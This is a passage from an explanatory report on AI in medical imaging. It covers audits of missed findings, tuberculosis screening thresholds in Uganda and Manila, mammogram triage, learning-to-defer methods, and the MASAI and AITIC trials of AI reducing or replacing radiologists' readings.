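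AI makes the choice more pressing, because it can check every eligible report instead of two a day. If radiologists could lose their jobs over confirmed misses, some would try to avoid flags. They could mention a "possible nodule" in doubtful cases, which would keep the language program from flagging the report but send more healthy patients for further tests. With a filter like Cross-Check QA's, which skips any case whose AI result the radiologist has opened, they could avoid flags by opening every result.

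A confirmed miss is also weak evidence of carelessness, because a faint shadow is much easier to see when software has drawn a box around it. In the LungIMPACT trial, described in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, some patients were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist or radiographer had dismissed a positive AI finding. The researchers know of only a few cases in which the dismissal was definitely an error.

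Still, a department can't ignore a radiologist who repeatedly misses large, obvious abnormalities. A reasonable compromise is to use the audit for private feedback and anonymous teaching cases, and to treat a worrying pattern as grounds for a separate assessment. Colleagues could re-read a random sample of that radiologist's scans, mixed with similar scans reported by others, without knowing who reported which. This would show how often the radiologist is wrong, including errors the AI also missed, and allow a fair comparison with the other radiologists.

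### How soon a correction must arrive

The time available to correct a signed diagnosis depends on the disease. Bleeding in the skull or a large lung clot can kill within hours, and a collapsed lung can also worsen quickly. A small lung nodule usually leads to another scan some months later, so a delay of a few days does little harm, provided the correction reaches the patient.

The faster audits are quick enough for nodules but not always for emergencies. The emergency department's nodule audit issued its addenda after a median of 11 hours, and 20 patients were told to have new follow-up scans. In Cross-Check QA, the department corrected the report and informed the care team within 24 hours of signing in 85% of confirmed misses. About 4 of the 26 patients waited longer, all with a missed bleed, clot or neck fracture. LiON produced its results the day after the scan, which is soon enough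 for most liver tumours.

An audit can't start until the scan has been reported. At Bhatia and colleagues' hospital trust, that could take up to three weeks after the scan, so even an instant audit could come too late. Someone must also be available to review the flags at night and at weekends, and to find patients who have gone home.

Retrospective audits can measure a department's misses but will rarely help a patient who needs urgent treatment. Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, checked 2,916 earlier head scans at a trauma centre in Melbourne. Aidoc's software flagged 20 scans, and a specialist found four missed bleeds among them. Later scans showed that two of the bleeds had already cleared. The emergency department contacted the other two patients, who had no lasting harm, but the audit was not the reason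 they avoided it.

For urgent findings, the comparison should happen before the radiologist signs the report. Shengjing Hospital has planned a randomised trial of this approach with 40,000 participants, listed in Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT*. On AI days, radiologists will save an unaided assessment before they see the AI's findings, and may then revise it. On control days, they will work without AI. The trial will compare missed liver cancers, later treatment and reporting time, so it could show what a warning before signing adds to ordinary practice. Because neither group will have an AI audit after signing, the trial won't show whether warning the radiologist beforehand works better than correcting the report the next day.

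## How does AI triage work where specialists are scarce?

Disagreement flags and audits both start from a scan that a clinician has read, but many tuberculosis programmes have nobody trained to read scans, and many primary care clinics have no eye specialist nearby. In these places, the AI reads the scan first, and staff use its score to decide who gets a confirmatory test or travels to a specialist. Hospitals with too few specialists can also use a score to decide which patients to prioritise.

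| Decision | Example | After a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a confirmatory test | Tuberculosis screening | A laboratory tests the person's sputum | The person usually goes home untested |
| Who goes to a specialist | Diabetic eye screening | An appointment at an eye clinic | Another photograph at the next screening |
| Who goes first | Mammograms in San Francisco | A radiologist reads the scan while the woman waits | A radiologist reads it later |

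A wrongly low score makes a woman in San Francisco wait longer, but a person with tuberculosis who goes home untested may stay ill for months and infect others.

### How software scores a chest X-ray

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* that more than ten million people develop it each year and that health authorities never learn of over three million of them. The researchers set up tents with portable X-ray machines near clinics, markets and transport hubs around Kampala, Uganda, and screened 52,835 people, with or without symptoms.

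A program called qXR gave each X-ray a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means tuberculosis is more likely, but the score is not a probability. Among people who gave sputum, the laboratory found tuberculosis in 0.8% of those who scored just above 0.1 and in 24% of those who scored 0.9 or more. Most people (83%) scored below 0.1.

Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that such software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over, wherever it recommends tuberculosis screening. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. WHO (2025) kept it unchanged in a new guideline.

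WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes a comparison of software with human readers of X-rays, covering three products in three independent evaluations. With thresholds set for about 90% sensitivity, the software had a specificity of 23% to 66% in screening. Human readers had a specificity of 14% to 63% and a sensitivity of 82% to 93%. WHO's experts concluded that the two differed little, although neither reached the 70% specificity that WHO wanted from a screening test. They also thought the comparison might be unfair to the software, because in many places general practitioners with no training in radiology read the X-rays.

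The main drawback they identified was that the software could detect only tuberculosis. A radiologist looking for tuberculosis might notice a tumour, but the software would not flag it. This matters most for people who came to a clinic because they felt ill and still need an explanation if they don't have tuberculosis.

In June 2025, WHO approved six products for computer-aided detection of TB after an independent evaluation. It still excludes children under 15 and reminds programmes to confirm a positive screen before starting treatment (announcement reproduced in EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025).

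### The safeguard is a laboratory test

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) have tuberculosis. At 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the software flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease and 2,970 of the 9,900 without it. The programme misses 10 cases and sends 3,060 people for testing, 34 for each true case it flags. The test is usually Xpert, which looks for the bacterium's DNA in sputum.

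The laboratory can correct most of the 2,970 false alarms, but it can't help the 10 people whose scores were too low, because nobody collects their sputum. A second reader might find some of them, but would have to look at 6,940 X-rays, and the programme uses software because it lacks readers. Checking for symptoms can also catch some of the people the software misses. Staff in a Manila programme also took sputum from anyone with fever, night sweats, weight loss, bloody sputum or a cough lasting two weeks, whatever the score.

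The laboratory test can also be wrong. In studies that used rapid molecular tests like Xpert for screening, WHO found a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 99%. If the same figures held after a positive X-ray, the laboratory would confirm only 62 of the 90 cases and wrongly diagnose about 30 of the other 2,970 people. These estimates are rough because those studies did not select people by X-ray score, but they are a good reason for a clinician to assess the patient before treatment.

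In Uganda, about 10% of people whom staff asked to cough up a sample couldn't do so. New guidelines recommend tongue swabs for adults and adolescents who can't produce a sample, according to allAfrica's copy of a WHO release from March 2026.

### What a new threshold changes

The table applies the Ugandan results to the 10,000 people in the example to show what happens when a programme changes the threshold on the same software.

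| Accuracy used | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for testing | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 70% | 3,060 | 10 |
| qXR in Uganda, threshold 0.1 | 89.9% | 83.6% | 1,714 | 10 |
| qXR in Uganda, threshold 0.5 | 79.1% | 94.8% | 594 | 21 |

Lowering the threshold from the manufacturer's recommended 0.5 to 0.1 sends 1,120 more people for testing and finds 11 more cases, or about 100 extra tests for each extra case.

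The specificity is much higher than in most earlier evaluations of qXR, which found values from under 50% to 62% at a sensitivity of 90%. Sung and colleagues explain that those studies counted only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays. Including everyone who came for screening adds many people with normal X-rays, whom the software correctly classifies as negative. The Ugandan method gives a better estimate of the number of tests for a programme that plans to X-ray everyone.

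The sensitivity is less certain. The team found 382 cases, but 43,886 people scored below 0.1 and gave no sputum. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of these people had tuberculosis, or about 44 missed cases. If the rate were 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, the number missed would be about 132. Sensitivity at the 0.1 threshold would then be about 75%, and the programme in the example would miss a quarter of its cases instead of a tenth.

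The figures also depend on prevalence, which WHO puts below 5% in most screening and at 10% to 20% among patients who come to a clinic with signs of tuberculosis. If 10% of the 10,000 people had tuberculosis, the AI at its original settings would send 3,600 for testing, only 18% more than before, but would miss 100 cases instead of 10.

### How a programme in Manila chose its threshold

WHO's toolkit for setting thresholds locally, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, requires a full research study, which many programmes can't afford. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that Médecins Sans Frontières used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila.

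Before the software was introduced, radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran the same X-rays through CAD4TB, which scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, and ranked the scores. The 224th highest score was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have matched the radiologists' referral rate, though not necessarily their choice of patients. The team started with a threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases.

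The other limit was the laboratory's capacity of 30 of these samples a day. The team screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could select at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks it selected 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Late results were a danger in Tondo because many people there move for work and might leave before anyone could treat them.

After nearly eight months, the team checked how many tuberculosis cases it was finding just above the threshold. Only 7 of the 473 people who scored between 28 and 31 had the disease, so the team raised the threshold again, to 32. The paper's counts show that each further increase misses more cases for every test it avoids.

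| Threshold raised | Tests saved | Cases missed | Tests saved per missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
| From 32 to 40 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| From 40 to 50 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| From 50 to 60 | 215 | 39 | 6 |

The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%). These figures exclude anyone with tuberculosis who scored below 28, who would also have been missed.

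Cheaper testing would let programmes use lower thresholds. The 2026 WHO guidelines allow laboratories with very few resources to pool sputum, testing several people's samples together. If the laboratory in the worked example pooled its 3,060 samples in groups of four and retested people individually only when their pool was positive, it would need about 1,100 tests. This assumes that dilution causes no missed cases.

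A programme can also set different thresholds for different people. In Uganda, tuberculosis was four times as common in men as in women, and older people had more abnormal X-rays from other causes. Sung and colleagues would use a threshold of 0.47 for men under 40 but 0.89 for women of 40 and over, in order to test everyone with at least a 2% chance of a positive result. This raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% without changing specificity, which means finding about two more of every 100 cases. The gain is small, and staff would have to explain why an older woman with a score of 0.8 gets no test when a young man with 0.5 does.

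There is little direct evidence that finding more cases helps patients, although it should. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* and found few studies that connect the software to cure or survival.

### Referral for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, often with no early symptoms. A nurse or assistant can photograph the retina in a primary care clinic, and an autonomous system such as IDx-DR then immediately determines whether the patient needs an eye specialist. No laboratory test follows, so each false alarm sends a patient on an unnecessary trip to the specialist, whose examination corrects the mistake.

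Unreadable photographs can cause more trips to a specialist than false alarms do. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied an early Google system in 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images, often because the nurses had no properly darkened room. Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part for fear of causing them needless hardship. Slow internet also held up the screening queue.

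In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients need a specialist, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If it can read every photograph, it refers about 93 people. If it can't read 210 people's photographs and refers them all, the total rises to about 283, three-quarters of them referred because of a poor photograph. Clinics can retake the photograph in a darker room, or send it to a specialist and spare the patient the journey unless the specialist can't read it either.

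### Same-day mammogram results in San Francisco

At a San Francisco hospital where 92% of patients have public insurance or none, radiologists usually read screening mammograms after the women have left. A woman with an abnormal scan comes back for more imaging, and often again for a biopsy. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a faster route for the women most likely to have cancer.

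A free model called Mirai used each woman's mammogram to estimate her risk of breast cancer within a year. The researchers used 114,229 earlier scans to find the score that marked the top 10% of risk. Setting the cutoff as a percentile let them match the number of women flagged to the clinic's capacity. Over about seven months, Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 women (12.7%). On one or two days a week, flagged women could choose to have a radiologist read their scan immediately, and 100 did.

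Of these 100 women, 94 had their mammograms read immediately. Thirty-one needed more imaging, and 26 of them had it the same day. The median time from mammogram to completed imaging was 1.3 hours, compared with about 36 days for flagged women on ordinary days. The median time to biopsy fell from 59 days to 20. Marks (2026) mentions in *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* that the process sometimes included a same-day biopsy, but only two women had one.

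Six of the 100 women had cancer, compared with 2 of 858 women Mirai had not flagged on the same days. Radiologists did not see the scores or any AI marks, but they knew why the 100 women had priority. They recalled 31% of these women, compared with 21.5% of flagged women on ordinary days. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists were readier to ask for more images because they knew about the risk and the woman was still in the building. So a system meant to change only the order of the work may also change the diagnosis.

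The researchers chose the fast-track days by staff availability, not at random, and the paper's senior author, Adam Yala, led Mirai's development. A randomised study, *Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence* (Friedewald, Jansen and colleagues, 2025), supports the general result. It found that AI prioritisation cut the average time to further imaging by 6.4 days, from 25.6, and the average time to a biopsy diagnosis by 16.8 days, from 55.9. The reductions are smaller than in San Francisco because these averages include the women whom the AI did not prioritise.

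### What happens to everyone else in the queue

Reordering a queue shortens some waits by lengthening others, because it adds no specialist time. Suppose one radiologist has 100 scans to read, each taking six minutes, and the AI moves 20 of them to the front. On average, those 20 scans move forward 40 places, or four hours, and the other 80 move back 10 places, or one hour. The total gain and the total loss are both 800 places.

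More generally, if the AI moves a fraction f of N scans to the front, and they were evenly spread through the queue before:

Average places gained by each flagged scan = (1 − f) × N ÷ 2

Average places lost by each other scan = f × N ÷ 2

The exchange is worthwhile if the flagged patients are the ones most likely to be harmed by waiting. Suppose 5 of the 100 patients are urgent and the AI flags 4 of them. Those four get their results four hours sooner, but the fifth waits an hour longer than without AI. That patient's low score may also reassure staff who might otherwise have noticed signs of illness.

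In San Francisco, 8 of the 25 cancers that screening found were in women whose AI scores were below the cut-off. Radiologists still read their mammograms, but these women did not qualify for the fast track. Only two of them were screened on fast-track days, too few to tell whether the programme delayed their diagnosis.

Women outside the programme did not wait measurably longer on fast-track days. Their median time to completed imaging was 37 days, compared with 40 on ordinary days. One reason is that the programme was small. The hospital screens about 31 women a day, so the figures suggest about three immediate readings and roughly one same-day imaging appointment per fast-track day. Radiologists could also postpone a fast-track case when they were busy. Waits varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 16 to 74 days, so the study could easily have missed a delay of a few days.

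Programmes that flag a larger share of women would delay the other scans more. Chung and colleagues report that Friedewald's team set its threshold to flag 14% of women but flagged 29% in practice. In a queue of 100 scans, flagging 29% pushes each unflagged scan back by more than 14 places on average, compared with about 6 places at the 12.7% flagged in San Francisco. Clinics can test such effects before they change their bookings. *Risk-Stratified Screening*, for example, simulates appointment schedules at a busy breast centre that offers same-day imaging to women whom an AI selects.

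The delay is worst when scans arrive as fast as radiologists can read them. New high-scoring scans then keep moving ahead of older scans with lower scores, and a patient with a wrongly low score can stay near the back for days. A maximum waiting time limits this harm by moving any scan that reaches it to the front, whatever its score.

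## Which cases can the AI settle without a clinician?

The strongest candidates are screening mammograms that the AI scores as low risk. In a Spanish trial, leaving them unread would have cut radiologists' readings by nearly two-thirds. Ordinary double reading found cancer in only about 1 in 1,800 of them. However, two radiologists read every one of those mammograms, so the trial could not show what happens to women whose mammograms go unread. Software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own has had European certification since 2022, but there is little sign that hospitals routinely use it that way.

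### A threshold for confidence

Selective prediction is the simplest way to choose the AI's cases. The AI decides the ones on which it is confident and defers the rest. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, measure confidence by how far the AI's estimated probability of disease, p, lies from 0.5:

Confidence = 2 × |p − 0.5|

A probability of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0, and a probability of 0.02 gives 0.96. The AI decides every case whose confidence reaches the threshold.

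Two important measures are coverage, which is the share of all cases that the AI decides, and the error rate on those decided cases. Suppose the AI scores 1,000 scans. At a threshold of 0.9, it decides 700 and gets 7 wrong, so coverage is 70% and the error rate is 1%. At a threshold of 0.6, it decides 900 and gets 27 wrong, so coverage rises to 90% and the error rate to 3%. But the AI gets 20 of the 200 added scans wrong, an error rate of 10%.

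The rule depends on calibration. If the AI is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.8 have the disease. The usual measure of calibration averages the mismatch over all cases, and Strong and colleagues point out that this can mislead when a disease is rare. Suppose the probabilities are accurate for 970 healthy-looking scans, but only half of the 30 scans with a probability of 0.8 show disease. The average mismatch is only 0.9 percentage points, although the AI is off by 30 points on the scans that matter most. Their remedy is to give more weight in the average to score ranges that contain few cases.

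### Comparing the AI with the clinician

Selective prediction takes no account of who receives the deferred case. If the AI is wrong on 10% of those 200 extra scans, a clinician who errs on 4% of them should read them, but one who errs on 12% should not. Learning to defer addresses this by training on past cases for which both the AI's and the clinician's answers are on record. It estimates how likely each is to be wrong on a new case, and hands the case over if:

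clinician's expected error + k < AI's expected error

Here k is the cost of the clinician's time, expressed in errors. A department that would accept one additional error to avoid 50 readings would set k at 1 ÷ 50, or 0.02. Three invented cases show how the rule works:

| Case | AI's expected error | Clinician's expected error | Clinician's error plus k | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A plainly normal scan | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.3% | The AI |
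| B. A shadow that old scans would explain | 15% | 5% | 7% | The clinician |
| C. A faint mark that is hard for anyone to judge | 20% | 25% | 27% | The AI |

In case A the clinician is slightly more accurate, but not by enough to justify the clinician's time. A confidence threshold would send case C to the clinician because the AI's confidence is low, whereas learning to defer would leave it with the AI because the clinician would probably do worse. Few departments would be comfortable leaving such a case with the AI. The sensible response may be another test, which neither method offers.

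The formula also treats all errors alike, which no hospital would do. Suppose the errors in case A are all missed cancers, and the hospital counts one miss as equal to 20 false alarms. The AI's expected error becomes 10% and the clinician's 6%, or 8% once the clinician's time is counted, so the scan now goes to the clinician. Much of the argument about which cases an AI may settle is about this weighting.

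### From CoDoC to a third option

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023, was an early medical version of the idea. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that it learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It uses these, without access to the image, to find the scores at which the AI has been more accurate than the clinician. Typically the AI decides cases with very low or very high scores, and the clinician decides the rest.

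On a large set of old British mammograms, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the ordinary reading process without missing more cancers. In simulations, clinicians would have had to read only about a third of the cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the work as theoretical because no clinician used the system. The clinicians' opinions came from their ordinary work, and people may read differently once they know the AI has declined a case.

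CoDoC is appealing because a hospital can add it to any AI product and train it on a few hundred examples. In screening, though, a random few hundred women would include only two or three with cancer, so the hospital would have to add many known cancers to the training set. CoDoC also treats all scans with the same AI score alike, even if the AI does badly on one kind of scan.

Later methods train on the images themselves and have a different weakness. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods with five that only estimate the AI's uncertainty. The study used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye. If a method defers the right photographs to a clinician, the AI should be more accurate on the rest.

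On test photographs from the same collection, both learned methods helped at first, but the performance of one fell after it deferred about 15% of cases, and that of the other after about 40%. The second method had learned a shortcut and deferred mostly glaucoma photographs, whether or not the AI would have classified them correctly. Sending likely glaucoma to a specialist does no harm, but a method that does only this gives no warning when the AI is about to miss glaucoma. Three of the five uncertainty methods worked as intended. A fourth, MC Dropout, made the AI's remaining decisions worse the more it deferred.

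The researchers then blurred the photographs or added visual noise. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only two uncertainty methods still worked properly. The better of these, SWAG, compares the answers of ten slightly different versions of the same network and defers when they vary. So measuring uncertainty may work better than a learned rule on degraded images. But the learned methods in this comparison applied a fixed penalty to each deferral and did not model how a clinician would read each photograph, so they lacked the main advantage of learning to defer.

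The most worrying result came from photographs taken with a camera that was absent from the original collection. None of the models classified these acceptably, so Wundram and Baumgartner considered it meaningless to test deferral on them. Yet hospitals most need deferral in this situation, because confident errors are dangerous, whereas an AI that defers on every photograph from a new camera is only useless. Hospitals can add fixed checks that don't depend on the AI's uncertainty estimates, such as a list of approved cameras or the minimum image quality that IDx-DR requires.

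In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) use a routing model that assigns each case to the AI alone, a clinician alone or, as a third option, a clinician who sees the AI's advice. The third option is meant for cases where the advice is likely to help. They tested this on 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had assessed with and without AI. For each of 14 possible findings, they combined the radiologists' answers into one.

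| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI advice | 92.3% |
| Routing between the AI and radiologists alone | 92.0% |
| Routing between all three | 97.5% |

The three-way system deferred 38.2% of the decisions. The gain is striking, but the paper's comparisons suggest a modest explanation. A routing model given only the finding in question, without the X-ray or the AI's score, also reached 97.5%. It must have learned who is better at spotting each finding, such as an enlarged heart, rather than which X-rays are difficult. A hospital could write these assignments down as a short list.

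It would also save less work than the percentage suggests. Each X-ray involves 14 decisions, so deferring 38.2% of them means about five per X-ray, and a radiologist might still have to open nearly every image. The combined answer of several radiologists is also unavailable on an ordinary shift. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger collections, with accuracies of 98.8% and 96.9%. For those collections, however, they simulated the answers of both the AI and the AI-assisted clinicians by randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones. Real errors cluster on hard scans, so there is less to gain from a routing model.

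### MASAI: one reader or two

None of these systems was used to decide who would diagnose a real patient. The Swedish MASAI trial did use an AI to allocate readers, with a much simpler rule. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, software that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the Transpara group, a human read every scan with the AI's marks on the screen, and a second human read only the scans that scored 10.

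The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
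| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. MASAI mainly tested whether this would lead to more interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which means the researchers decided in advance how much worse the new method could be and still pass. They allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI arrangement passed.

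The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% reduction that ecancer reported as a finding has a confidence interval that includes no change. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer large or aggressive interval cancers with AI, but only as descriptive counts.

The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Based on the rates, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 instead of 93. If the additional cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would have fallen much further, so most of the 76 would apparently have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some of those women will have gained from earlier treatment, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. It is somewhat reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the additional cancers were invasive and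 that the lowest-grade form of DCIS did not increase.

In MASAI, scans in the AI group usually had one reader instead of two, but that reader also saw the AI's marks, which may have made up for the missing second reader. A service that adopted single reading without the marks could not rely on these results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. The radiologists' experience matters more when many scans have only one reader.

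### AITIC: leaving low-risk scans unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a bolder rule with the same software. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the trial's results for 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, scans the software classified as low risk counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, low risk meant a score from 1 to 7, which covered 19,917 scans, or 64%.

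The trial had a paired design. The researchers put every scan through both strategies, so two radiologists without AI also read the scans that the software had cleared. Because the trial compared the strategies on the same women, differences between groups could not distort the results, and it needed fewer participants than a randomised trial. More importantly, the radiologists could find cancers in the cleared scans that the AI strategy would have missed.

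| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The workload fell by 63.6%. Both strategies found 174 of the cancers, the AI strategy alone found 54 and standard reading alone found 24. The software had cleared 11 of those 24, and radiologists with AI support had read the other 13 scans but not recalled the women.

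The increase in detection came from the 11,384 scans that radiologists read with AI support. In these scans, standard reading found 187 cancers and AI-supported reading found 228, or 41 more. Clearing scans could only reduce detection, because nobody reads a cleared scan. Standard reading found 11 cancers in the cleared scans, so the net gain was 30. On these figures, a service that used AI support without clearing any scans would find more cancers than AITIC's strategy did, but radiologists would have to read far more scans.

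The recall rate was 14.8% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The trial allowed an increase of only 5%, so the AI strategy failed its non-inferiority test for recall. Allegretto wrongly says in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed. About 220 more women had to return for tests, or roughly seven for each additional cancer found.

Clearing cannot explain this increase either, so the radiologists must have recalled more women from the scans left to them, perhaps because of the AI's marks or because they knew the AI had removed the easy scans. The San Francisco radiologists who knew their patients had high scores also recalled more of them. The extra recalls in AITIC came with ordinary digital mammography, where the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and cancer detection by 1.6 per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, which builds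 a layered picture of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles, both stayed about the same.

### What the cleared scans contained

Standard readers found 11 cancers in the 19,917 scans that the AI cleared, or about one per 1,800 scans. In the scans that the AI did not clear, the two strategies together found one cancer per 47 scans. So the AI separated the two groups well, and its error rate on the cases it decided was very low.

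Most of the 11 cancers were hard to see. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that 10 of the 11 (91%) had been detected by only one of the two standard readers. The company also compares these 11 with the 54 cancers that radiologists missed without AI. That comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the AI strategy as a whole missed 24 of the cancers that standard reading found. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours AI.

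Nine of the 11 were on tomosynthesis scans. Based on the workload figures, the software cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis scans and 10,760 ordinary mammograms, so it missed roughly one detectable cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans, compared with one per 5,400 cleared mammograms. The numbers are small, but the overall rate may not apply to a service that uses tomosynthesis, and a stricter threshold might be wise there.

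Finding those 11 cancers took 39,834 human readings. At 59 seconds each, the time for a routine mammogram in the GEMINI study, that is about 650 hours, or 59 hours per cancer. Tomosynthesis usually takes longer. In GEMINI, specialists spent at most five hours reviewing flagged scans for each cancer they found. A service short of radiologists would therefore find more cancers by moving their time from low-scoring scans to scans on which the AI and the readers disagree. A single reader for the cleared scans, as in MASAI, would have caught about 6 of the 11 cancers in half the time.

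The count of 11 leaves out cancers that the software cleared and both standard readers also missed. These do not weigh against clearing, because double reading would not have helped those women. The paired design also prevents a comparison of interval cancers between the strategies, because each woman has only one outcome. If the AI strategy would have sent a woman home but the standard readers recalled her, doctors treated her cancer, so nobody can know whether it would have caused symptoms before the next screen. To learn that, a trial would have to randomise women and leave some scans unread.

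### Certified to clear mammograms

Services can already buy software that does this. In September 2026, Vara announced the first European certification for an AI that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads every scan the software does not clear, and the system returns a site to full human reading if its daily checks go outside set limits. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* gives the company's estimate that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so in principle AI could clear even more scans than AITIC did.

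The certificate and the best trial evidence are for different products. ScreenPoint Medical acknowledges that Transpara, which AITIC tested, is not approved for use without a radiologist. Vara cites PRAIM as important evidence for its product, but radiologists in PRAIM still read the scans that the software tagged as normal. No woman's mammogram went unread in either trial. The low error rate in AITIC makes letting software clear scans look reasonable for some programmes, but another company's software may not match that rate because its threshold and mistakes will differ.

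### Normal chest X-rays

Autonomous reporting of chest X-rays has a longer history. Oxipit's ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022, looks for scans with no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. This is easier than making a full diagnosis. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands first explored AI-written reports with Oxipit in 2018, but found that the software could not account for enough of the patient's circumstances. The hospital and the company then turned to the narrower question of whether an X-ray is normal.

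The share of X-rays that ChestLink can settle depends heavily on the patients. AuntMinnie reports that in a Danish hospital study, the software cleared 120 of the 429 X-rays that radiologists considered normal, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. In a Finnish study of 9,579 X-rays from primary care, Oxipit reports that ChestLink recognised 36.4% of the normal ones, or about 18% of the total. This share was higher than in the Danish study mainly because nearly half of the Finnish patients had normal X-rays, compared with 28% of the Danish patients.

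A hospital should ask for the error rate among the cases the software decides, which was about 1 in 170 in the Finnish study. The study's sensitivity of 99.8% means one error per 500 abnormal X-rays, but the software never tried to settle most of the abnormal X-rays. About 4,935 X-rays were abnormal, and the software cleared about 10 of them, along with about 1,690 normal ones. Oxipit says that the software missed no critical findings, and many chest abnormalities are harmless, so this error rate is not comparable with one missed cancer in 1,800 mammograms.

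The same calculation works for Leiden, where tests on about 20,000 X-rays gave a sensitivity of 99.9% and a coverage of 15% to 20%. About half of the hospital's chest X-rays are normal, so the software would have cleared roughly 10 abnormal X-rays among 3,000 to 4,000, or about 1 in 350.

These studies do not strongly support leaving X-rays unread. They compare the software with radiologists' opinions, and none shows what later happened to patients whose X-rays nobody read. The Finnish study used old X-rays, and the figures for both Finland and Leiden come from the company that sells the product.

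It is also unclear whether autonomous reporting is in routine use. Sectra, which bought Oxipit in April 2026, offers a version that reports and signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist, according to its page *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Sectra recommends it for hospitals that already use a semi-autonomous version and are ready to remove normal X-rays from the worklist. Leiden has not taken that step. According to Oxipit, the hospital holds that a physician must validate each result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor.

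That requirement removes much of the benefit. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each takes three or four minutes to report. Clearing 15% to 20% of them would save 170 to 310 hours a year, but only if nobody had to look at them. A quick check would take up some of that time, and people who expect to see a normal X-ray may check it poorly. Early pilots are testing whether radiographers or physician assistants could make the first check instead.

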